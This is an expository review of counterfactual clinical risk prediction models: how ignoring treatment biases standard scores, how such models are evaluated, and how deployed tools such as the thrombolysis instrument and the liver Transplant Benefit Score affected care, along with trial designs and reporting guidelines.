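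The simulated patients were ideal for the marginal structural model because the data included the only confounder and the formula for the weights was correct. The simulation therefore shows how much ignoring treatment can harm predictions, but not how well the model works on real records.

Sperrin and colleagues compared the marginal structural model with a standard model that ignored statins, using real data on 2.97 million people, 5.7% of whom started a statin during follow-up. They tested both models on the people in this dataset who never started a statin. The odds of cardiovascular disease in this group were about 12% higher than the standard model predicted, while the marginal structural model's predictions were almost exactly right on average. The marginal structural model put 26.2% of patients above the 10% treatment threshold, compared with 22.6% for the standard model.

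Statins cannot account for this difference. The marginal structural model estimated that they lower the odds by only about 10%. Even if everyone had been taking them, withdrawing them would have raised the odds by about 11%, and fewer than 6% of people ever started. The difference may exist because the researchers also weighted the marginal structural model, but not the standard model, to account for people who left the database. The choice of test group could also explain it, because immortal time bias makes a standard score seem too low for people who never start a statin, even if statins have no effect.

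### Testing each model on different outcomes

Xu and colleagues validated their models on 537,629 people from 135 general practices that they had not used to develop the models. Their statin-naive model, which fixed the effect of statins at a 25% reduction in risk, scored slightly better than the standard model.

| | Brier score, standard | Brier score, statin-naive | C-index, standard | C-index, statin-naive |
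|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.739 | 0.741 |
| Women | 0.278 | 0.275 | 0.787 | 0.789 |

The Brier scores are high because the calculation included only people who had an event or whom the researchers could follow for the full ten years. Events are much more common in that group than in the population.

A bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues tested the two models against different outcomes. They compared the standard model's predictions with what actually happened, and the statin-naive model's predictions with reconstructed survival times. The improvement therefore reflects a change of outcomes as well as a change of model, and the reconstruction used the same 25% effect as the model. They found similar results when they repeated the analysis on 463,017 people who never started a statin, whose survival times needed no reconstruction. That check avoids the circularity but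 selects people by what happened after the prediction, as Sperrin and colleagues did.

The new model had little effect on treatment decisions. The share of people above the 10% threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1% in men and from 33.5% to 34.8% in women. Among 60-year-old men, 55 of the 1,985 who would have had an event without statins moved above the threshold, as did 62 of the 1,480 who would not have, and nobody moved below the threshold. A health service could probably get much the same result by slightly lowering the threshold for the standard score.

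In a commentary on this study, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) called the method pragmatic and promising. Other researchers have since used reconstructed survival times for other purposes. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* (2024) used them to compare ways of choosing a treatment threshold, because about 20% of the people started statins during follow-up. The results for every threshold, including those for standard scores, therefore depend partly on the assumed statin effect.

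The four causal models that Sperrin and colleagues (2026) built for cardiovascular risk are also hard to compare directly. The c-index was 0.869 for the standard model, 0.880 for the two models of risk without blood pressure drugs, and 0.868 and 0.871 for the two models of risk under continued current treatment. The higher c-index of 0.880 does not show that those two models rank patients best, because the researchers had to construct separate survival times for each treatment strategy, and they say that no common dataset could test all of the models. The standard model's c-index does not reflect its most serious fault, which is that it made blood pressure drugs appear harmful.

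### Two American scores and statin use

*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) compares how well two American scores reflect risk without statins. The study included 193,885 patients and analysed those who took no statins during follow-up as a separate group. In this group, the newer score, PREVENT, underestimated risk, while the older Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) came closer to the observed risk.

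Neither score is a counterfactual model. The result suggests that an older standard score can sometimes predict untreated risk better than a newer one, perhaps because the cohorts used to develop the Pooled Cohort Equations date largely from before statins were common. But immortal time bias probably raises this group's observed risk above the true untreated risk, which would make PREVENT look worse than it is and favor a score that predicts higher risks.

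### Prostate surgery in Turin

Outside cardiology, *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) studied 710 men in Turin with prostate cancer that had not spread. Surgeons removed the prostates of 302 of them within six months of diagnosis. Over five years, the cancer spread in 48 men, and another 83 died of other causes before it had spread.

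The researchers started with a well-known model from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center that predicts whether the cancer will spread. They refitted it to the real patients, ignoring surgery. They then used the g-formula to simulate 7,090 similar men who never had surgery, and refitted the model to them. On the simulated men, the standard version had an AUC of 0.83 and the counterfactual version 0.84. Their calibration slopes, which should be 1, were 1.07 and 1.02. Switching to the counterfactual version moved 11.6% of the real patients into a different risk band, 7.1% upwards and 4.5% downwards.

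Zugna and colleagues call the improvement marginal, and even a marginal improvement was to be expected because they fitted the counterfactual version to the same simulated men they tested it on. The narrow confidence intervals reflect only chance variation among thousands of simulated men, not the much greater uncertainty from having only 48 real cases of spread.

Ignoring surgery may still make the standard version underestimate risk. In the real data, surgery appeared to cut the rate of death from other causes by 61%. Removing a prostate can't do that, so surgeons probably chose healthier men, as Zugna and colleagues acknowledge. The g-formula treated the difference as an effect of surgery, so in the simulation without surgery, too many men died of other causes, some before their cancer could spread. This made the simulated risk of spread too low. When the researchers tested the standard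 version on the 408 real men who did not have early surgery, it underestimated their risk. Those men may have differed from the rest in other ways, so neither test shows how large the error is.

### Calls to a child-welfare hotline

The strongest results in favour of counterfactual models come from outside medicine. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues studied scores that help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An investigation may prevent further harm, so it is analogous to a medical treatment.

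The simulation began with 100,000 synthetic cases in two groups. The groups had the same risk without treatment, but 71% of one group received treatment and only 40% of the other. Treatment cut risk by 90%. Overall, 40% of cases would have had a bad outcome without treatment, and 17% had one under the simulated decisions.

Under these conditions, a standard score can even rank cases in the wrong order. By the simulation's formulas, a case in the less-treated group with an untreated risk of 50% has a 50% chance of treatment and a risk under current care of 27.5%. A case in the other group with the same untreated risk has an 83% chance of treatment and a risk under current care of 12.6%. A case in the less-treated group with an untreated risk of 88% has an 88% chance of treatment, which lowers its risk under current care to 18%. A perfect standard score would therefore rank it below the case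 at 27.5%, although its untreated risk is higher.

The counterfactual model was better than the standard one on the true untreated outcomes, although the standard model seemed better on observed outcomes. The researchers knew the true outcomes because they had simulated them. Doubly robust estimates came closest to the truth. Adding treatment to the standard model as a predictor did not solve the problem.

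The real data consisted of more than 30,000 calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with over 1,000 variables for each. The models predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months. The choice of test again decided which model won:

- On all observed outcomes, the standard model looked better.
- On calls that nobody investigated, the two models looked equally good.
- On doubly robust estimates for all calls, the counterfactual model ranked cases better and was better calibrated.

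The choice of evaluation method also affected conclusions about race. When evaluated on observed outcomes, the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated across racial groups, because workers had investigated a larger share of the cases involving black families and so reduced their risk. The doubly robust estimates showed that the counterfactual model was well calibrated for both black and white families, and that the standard model underestimated risk for both.

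The doubly robust estimates rely on the assumption that the records contain nearly everything that influenced the hotline workers, so Coston and colleagues added a check that does not need it. Social workers later removed some of the children from their homes, presumably those in the most danger, and a good risk score should have given those cases high scores. The standard model's AUC for predicting removal was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the counterfactual model's was 0.62. If workers had used the scores to choose half of the calls for investigation, the standard model would have missed nearly 50% of the children who were later removed, and the counterfactual model 27%.

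This is better evidence than another weighted estimate, but it assumes that the social workers judged danger well. Removal is also a different outcome from a new report. People may be less likely to report a family again once the child has been removed, so the standard model could predict new reports accurately and still predict danger poorly. That is a good reason not to use the model to decide which calls to investigate.

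### Changing the inputs of a standard score

Doctors who have only a standard score often estimate the benefit of a change by altering the score's inputs, for example from "smoker" to "ex-smoker". Lin and colleagues compared this shortcut with their two causal methods in New Zealand's PREDICT cohort. One method estimates the relative risk by weighting, and the other takes it from published research. The table shows the median five-year cardiovascular risk among the people eligible for each change.

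| Change | Risk now | Inputs altered | Weighting | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 3.9% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Lower blood pressure without drugs | 4.9% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Start blood pressure drugs | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Lower cholesterol without drugs | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Start cholesterol drugs | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |

For quitting smoking, the shortcut slightly overstates the benefit compared with the causal methods, but all three would lead to the same advice. For lowering blood pressure, the two causal estimates differ more from each other than either does from the shortcut's. For a person with a risk of 4.9%, the estimated reduction is 1.7 percentage points using the published effect but only 0.3 using weighting.

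In four of the five rows, the shortcut came closer to the published effect than weighting did, even though weighting is a causal method and the shortcut is not. However, the weighted estimates were very imprecise. For lowering blood pressure, the 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.54 to 1.31, which includes the results of both other methods.

The shortcut's results also depend on which inputs the user changes. For blood pressure drugs, Lin and colleagues switched the drug input to "yes" and set systolic pressure to 130. Changing only the drug input made the drugs appear to raise risk by 41%.

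The correct estimates are unknown. The published effects are the most believable for drugs, since they come largely from trials, but they do not always match the change in question. For example, the published effect of lowering blood pressure is for each 10 mmHg reduction, but Lin and colleagues applied it once to everyone, however far their pressure had to fall. All three methods started from the standard score's risk, so the study compared estimates of the treatment effect and did not test the untreated risk.

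### When a standard score is good enough

How far a standard score understates untreated risk depends mainly on how many patients get the treatment and how well it works. If the treated patients have the same underlying risk as everyone else and start straight away,

risk under current care = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × relative risk reduction).

For a group with an untreated risk of 20%, a perfect standard score would give the following results.

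| Share treated | Treatment cuts risk by 25% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.8% | 19.5% | 19.1% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 11.0% | 3.8% |

Statins in England are close to the top left of this table. About 14% of the people in Xu and colleagues' study started one, so if statins cut risk by 25%, the formula gives an error of about 0.35 percentage points on a risk of 10%. A badly estimated treatment effect could easily cause a larger error in a counterfactual model. The asthmatic patients with pneumonia whom hospitals sent to intensive care were nearer the bottom right. A hospital often knows roughly how many of its patients get a treatment and what trials have found, so it can do this calculation before deciding whether to build a new model.

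Standard scores are also easier to defend if the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. Patients with the highest untreated risk then gain the most, and a doctor can estimate the benefit by multiplying a patient's untreated risk by the proportional reduction found in trials. If the proportion varies, a patient whose risk falls by half, from 10% to 5%, gains 5 percentage points, while one whose risk falls by a tenth, from 30% to 27%, gains 3. A standard score would rank the second patient higher, as would a counterfactual model that predicts only untreated risk. Ranking these patients correctly requires a model of how the effect varies, and few trials are large enough to test one.

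Sometimes a service only needs to rank patients, for instance to fill a fixed number of places on a prevention programme. The statin and prostate studies give little reason to replace a standard score for this purpose, since the AUC or c-index usually differed by about 0.01 or less. In the simulations by Sperrin and colleagues (2018), every model ranked the untreated patients identically because there was only one risk factor.

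A standard ranking becomes unreliable when doctors give an effective treatment mainly to the patients at highest risk, or to one group much more than another. Coston and colleagues' synthetic cases had both problems. Rankings can also shift when treatment habits change. In Schulam and Saria's simulation, a new treatment policy reversed the standard model's ordering of about 7% of patient pairs. A service that plans to use a score to change who gets treated should therefore check how strongly treatment already depends on the score's predictors, even if it needs only the ranking.

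## Tools in clinical use and their effect on patients

A risk score can help patients only by changing their care. Even an accurate score does no good if doctors ignore it or would have made the same decisions without it, and it does harm if it leads them to treat the wrong people. The usual measures of accuracy may not reveal that harm, which can even raise the AUC.

### When harm makes a score look better

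In an example from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The hospital reserves it for the patients likely to live longest, using a score researchers built to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it helps most.

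Suppose the hospital has 500 patients with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and leaves it at 60% for the others.

| | Everyone treated | Score in use |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 200 | 100 |
| AUC of the score | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hundred more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

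The opposite can happen with a preventive drug. Suppose 1,000 people are not taking the drug, and half have a 20% risk of a heart attack while the other half have a 10% risk. Doctors then use a score to find the high-risk half and give them the drug, which lowers their risk to 15%. Using the score prevents 25 heart attacks, but its AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might stop using the score.

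The proof covers a simple case in which doctors treated everyone or nobody before the score was introduced. The score divides patients into two groups, only one group's treatment changes, and the mix of patients stays the same. Anyone who knows the old treatment policy and how doctors use the score can then tell from the change in AUC whether the score helped or harmed patients.

| Doctors use the score to treat | Before the score | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
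|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |

Whether using the score benefits patients does not depend on its AUC before deployment, so even excellent results in an outside hospital do not guarantee benefit. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found cases where deployment caused harm without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. In some of these cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment.

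Hospitals seldom treat everyone or nobody, and most scores have more than two values, so a manager could rarely rely on this table. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it for judging scores that hospitals have already deployed without proper tests, and they don't recommend it for new ones. Their general warning that a score can predict well and still harm patients applies more widely. They point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring AI tools concentrates on predictive performance, which would not reveal that using the radiotherapy score was causing deaths.

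### When calibration stays the same

A calibration check would have flagged a problem at the cancer hospital, where the score predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survived after deployment. The same check would also have flagged a problem in the preventive drug case, because high-risk patients did better than predicted.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a score is well calibrated on data from before doctors used it and stays calibrated afterwards, then for each kind of patient either the treatment did not change or it has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a score is useless for treatment decisions.

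That conclusion is slightly too strong, because outcomes other than the predicted one also matter. If the cancer hospital had instead used its score to treat only fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 40% and 60%. The score would have remained perfectly calibrated, yet 500 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

The theorem also concerns a single prediction of the outcome under current care. A counterfactual model that predicted 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours would be right under either treatment policy. Its predictions would not go out of date just because doctors acted on them, an advantage over a standard score. To help patients, the model would still have to lead doctors to better treatment decisions.

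### A thrombolysis calculator in the emergency department

The Thrombolytic Predictive Instrument, one of the earliest tools to show risks with and without treatment, was tested in a randomised trial more than twenty years ago. It was software in an electrocardiograph, the machine that records the heart's electrical activity. When a patient arrived with a heart attack, the top of the printed recording showed the estimated risks of death and haemorrhage with and without thrombolysis (treatment with clot-dissolving drugs).

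*Benefit from thrombolysis in acute MI was predicted in the emergency department* (McGinn, 1998) summarises how developers built the prediction tool. They pooled the records of 4,911 patients from 13 clinical trials and used logistic regression to predict five outcomes, including death within 30 days. They fitted the mortality models to two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the other third. The AUCs ranged from 0.77 for cardiac arrest to 0.84 for death within 30 days.

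The treatment effect came from this regression. Although the records were from trials, 71% of the patients had received thrombolysis, which suggests that nearly everyone did in some of the trials. The comparison of treated and untreated patients was therefore probably not fully randomised, because it was partly between patients in different trials. The estimated odds ratio for death within 30 days was 0.30, which would lower a 10% risk to about 3%. The large thrombolysis trials of the 1980s found that treatment cut mortality by about a fifth to a quarter, which would lower the same risk to about 8%. The odds ratio may apply only to certain patients, such as those treated very early, but the difference is a reason to doubt the printed benefits, and the AUC for mortality cannot show whether they are correct.

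*Use of the electrocardiograph-based thrombolytic predictive instrument* (Selker, Beshansky and Griffith, 2002) reports a trial in which 28 American hospitals randomly assigned 1,197 patients over 22 months to have the instrument's predictions printed on their electrocardiograms or left off. The table shows the share who received thrombolysis.

| Patients | Without predictions | With predictions |
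|---|---|---|
| All (1,197) | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Heart attack in the lower wall of the heart (732) | 61.1% | 67.6% |
| Heart attack in the front wall (465) | 59.5% | 53.9% |
| Women (398) | 48.1% | 58.2% |
| Doctor consulted by telephone (271) | 47.3% | 63.2% |

Overall, the predictions did not significantly change how many patients received thrombolysis, or how many received it within an hour. The share who had any treatment to reopen the artery, including angioplasty, rose from 67.6% to 70.3%, which could also be due to chance. Selker and colleagues emphasise the significant increases among women, patients with lower-wall heart attacks and patients whose doctor was consulted by telephone. The increase in the telephone group is the most plausible, since a doctor who is not with the patient has little other information.

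However, subgroup results from a trial with no overall effect are weak evidence. In one subgroup, patients with front-wall heart attacks, thrombolysis became less common, although earlier trials had found that it saves the most lives in these patients. The fall was not statistically significant, but if it was real, the tool moved treatment towards patients who benefit less.

The trial measured how often doctors gave thrombolysis, but giving it more often is not always better. The American College of Cardiology's *Use of the Electrocardiograph-Based Thrombolytic Predictive Instrument* (2010), a short critique, points out that the tool did not account for contraindications, the conditions that make thrombolysis too dangerous. The trial report also did not state how many of the patients were good candidates for it. The trial therefore does not show whether the changes in treatment were improvements.

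A trial of this size could not have detected an effect on survival. If thrombolysis lowers the risk of death by 2.5 percentage points, treating an extra 1.6% of patients would prevent about one death for every 2,500 patients whose predictions were printed.

### Breast cancer and liver transplants

PREDICT Breast, which is unrelated to New Zealand's PREDICT score, is a free online calculator for women who have had surgery for early breast cancer. The calculator shows the chance of surviving for a given number of years after surgery alone, and how much hormone therapy, chemotherapy and some other drugs would add to that chance. Its developers estimated prognosis from English cancer registry records and took the treatment effects from pooled randomised trials, a combination that Lin and colleagues recommend.

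The developers validated PREDICT Breast by comparing predicted with observed deaths in another English region. This comparison does not test the predicted benefit of each drug separately, and it cannot show whether women who see the calculator's predictions make better choices or live longer.

Since 2018, the United Kingdom has used the Transplant Benefit Score to allocate most livers from deceased donors among adults on the waiting list. One model predicts how long a patient would live over the next five years with the available liver, another predicts how long they would live without a transplant, and the score is the difference. Both models were built from registry records, so unmeasured confounding could distort the score.

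Researchers and journalists have reported that the score gives younger patients low priority. Much of the problem arises because the score counts only the first five years of survival. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient would gain 27 years and the older one 11. Within the first five years, however, the younger patient would gain 2 years and the older one 4, so the older patient ranks higher.

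Better statistical adjustment would not fix this, because both models could be perfectly accurate for five years and the prediction estimand's horizon would still be too short for the decision. The five-year limit also makes the ranking depend mainly on the no-transplant model when most recipients survive that long, as it would with the American liver models validated by Keogh and van Geloven. The health service introduced the score nationwide, so no similar patients remained under the old system for comparing survival.

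### Why trials are scarce

Few randomised trials have tested whether tools that compare a patient's risks under different treatments improve outcomes. Researchers tested the counterfactual models of 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections on simulated patients or existing data, not in clinical use. Standard scores are also rarely tested for their effect on patients. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) note that publications on clinical risk models have increased nearly fourfold over three decades, but only a small fraction evaluate this effect. Trials of other machine-learning tools are becoming more common, and Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) cite several from medicine in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*.

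Researchers often report comparisons of past patients, and VentPilot is a recent example from intensive care. Published in October 2026, it recommends ventilator settings that it learned from the records of 3,002 patients. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the developers compared other past patients whose care had resembled the recommendations with those whose care had not. After weighting, the first group had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

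No patient in that study received care guided by VentPilot. Some patients may have been easier to keep on the recommended settings because their lungs were healthier in ways the records didn't show. Those patients would have come off the ventilator sooner whatever the software recommended. The developers also estimated that VentPilot's policy would perform better than the doctors, but that estimate relies on recorded data too.

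Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of a tool's effect on patients. Researchers randomly give some doctors or hospitals access to the tool, then compare the average outcomes of all their patients with those of patients whose doctors or hospitals don't have it. If individual patients were randomised instead, a doctor could apply what they learned from the tool's predictions for one patient to another in the control group. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a tool is easier, but other changes at the same time could explain the difference.

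Such trials have to be very large because a tool affects only the patients whose treatment it changes. Suppose it changes one decision in ten, and each change lowers that patient's risk by 5 percentage points, a large effect. The average risk then falls by only half a percentage point. A trial would need about 110,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9.5%, and more if it randomised hospitals instead of individual patients. By the time the trial finished, the developers would probably have updated the model.

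### Comparing patients near a threshold

When a rule triggers treatment at a certain predicted risk, researchers can estimate the treatment's effect by comparing patients just below and just above the cut-off, which is called a regression discontinuity design. If a clinic refers everyone with a risk of 10% or more to a prevention programme, people at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical, but only the second group is referred. A difference in their outcomes is therefore evidence of the referral's effect. The design works best when doctors apply the threshold strictly, which is also when inverse probability weighting fails.

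The ordinary version assumes that the model and the threshold stay fixed. Suppose the clinic fills up and raises its threshold from 10% to 14%, then recalibrates the model on its recent patients. A person with a predicted risk of 12% is referred in January but not in June, and her predicted risk in June may depend on what happened to the January patients. Pooling everyone by their distance from the threshold would mix people who are not alike.

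Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues solve this by recalculating each patient's risk under every version of the model and threshold the clinic has used so far. This gives each patient a profile of scores, and the analyst compares patients whose profiles are similar. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a model of the outcome given the profile, separately for people who were and were not referred. A profile can contain thousands of scores, but most versions are so alike that a few summary numbers capture it.
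2. Use the two fits to predict each patient's outcome with and without referral.
3. Average the predictions over patients whose current score is close to the threshold, and take the difference.

The analyst can reconstruct the profiles only if the clinic keeps every old version of its model. The method also assumes that average outcomes under each option change smoothly with the scores, so that only treatment can cause a jump in observed outcomes at the threshold.

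In one simulation, a prevention programme had room for 30% of patients. The risk threshold for referral started at 10% and was adjusted after every 100 patients to match this capacity, settling at about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true figure was 24.7. In another simulation, the estimated fall in cholesterol from a drug was 2.0 mg/dL (interval 1.0 to 3.1), and the true fall was 1.7. The simulated clinics followed their thresholds perfectly, whereas a real doctor might refer a patient at 9% because of other concerns, or repeat a blood pressure measurement until the score reached the threshold.

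This design estimates the effect of the programme on people near the threshold. It does not show what happens to people far above the threshold, or whether choosing patients by the score is better than leaving the choice to doctors. Clinics can still use it to check a counterfactual model's predictions. If the model predicts that a statin lowers a 10% risk by 2.5 percentage points, a clinic that prescribes at 10% can compare that figure with the difference it observes at that threshold.

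### Using an old trial to judge a new model

The result of a hospital's randomised trial of a model applies only to the version tested. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate how an updated model would have performed in the same trial. Their method gives a range instead of a single figure.

One example is software that suggests a diagnosis from a chest X-ray. Researchers run a new model on the X-rays from a trial of the old model, then compare its suggestions with the old model's and with the true diagnoses. Suppose that 1,000 patients in the trial had doctors who saw the old model's suggestions. For 900 of them, both models make the same suggestions, so the researchers assume that the outcomes would have been the same, with 810 surviving. For the other 100, the old model was wrong and the new one is right. Sixty of these patients survived. If a correct suggestion never does harm,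 between 60 and all 100 would have survived with the new model, and overall survival would have been between 87% and 91%.

New errors widen the range. If the new model misdiagnosed 20 of the 900 patients whom the old one had diagnosed correctly, and 18 of those 20 had survived, the lower limit would fall to 85.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also account for trust by assuming that doctors follow a model more readily for the kinds of patients on whom it performs well. For those patients, its correct suggestions therefore help more and its mistakes do more damage. The researchers can optionally assume that one suggestion, such as leaving the diagnosis to the radiologist, has the same effect as having no model, which lets them use the trial's control group as well.

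If the old trial included more than one model, researchers can use its data to test these assumptions. They can look at patients for whom one model was right and another wrong, and check whether those whose doctors saw the correct suggestion did worse than those whose doctors saw the wrong one. If they did, the assumption that correct suggestions do no harm is false. Passing the check does not prove the assumption, especially for a future model.

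The method has a more basic limitation for these risk models, because it works best when researchers eventually learn the right answer for everyone in the trial, and it requires that the prediction cannot change that answer. A pneumonia diagnosis can meet both conditions, but a patient's untreated risk meets neither, since nobody sees the untreated outcome of a treated patient, and a prediction that leads to treatment changes the outcome. The radiotherapy example also shows that a score can do harm even when it correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. The method is therefore promising for diagnostic software, but it cannot yet replace a new trial of a tool that predicts risk under each treatment.

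### What the reporting guidelines require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), by Collins, Moons and colleagues, sets out the standard checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Its items on results, as given in a template in *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026), include the treatments participants received. Authors should also explain, where relevant, how they handled those treatments in the analysis. A paper on a statin score could meet both requirements by reporting that 14% of patients started a statin and that the analysis ignored this. A doctor reading it would still have to work out that the score does not give the risk without a statin.

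*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging the quality of models and of the studies that test them. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it. The questions cover topics such as sample size, missing data and overfitting, and none of the 34 mentions treatment. Yet Moons and colleagues give QR4, a British cardiovascular score, as an example of a model used to help decide whether to prescribe drugs.

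PROBAST+AI separately covers whether a model's data match its intended use, so a reviewer could still object to a mismatch. The reviewer could fairly object to using inpatient pneumonia records to decide who can stay at home, but would have to think of that objection unprompted. The question on performance suggests checking calibration, discrimination and net benefit, but the first two can miss the kind of harm that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe.

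Van Geloven and colleagues want both guidelines to include the prediction estimand, so that researchers always state the treatment conditions under which their predictions hold. For QRISK3, one line would be enough: the ten-year risk if doctors keep prescribing statins as they did in England during the study. For models meant to guide treatment, they also recommend describing the patients for whom every option is possible, starting follow-up at the moment of decision, and stating and justifying the causal assumptions. In a 2024 response to TRIPOD+AI, van Amsterdam, Cinà, Didelez and others asked developers to report which treatments a model targets and how they expect it to change decisions. The second request is especially useful because developers would have to say, before a hospital starts using the model, whose care should change.

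Another group published a protocol in 2022 for a reporting guideline specific to causal and counterfactual prediction models. When van Geloven and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2025, they cited the protocol but no finished guideline.
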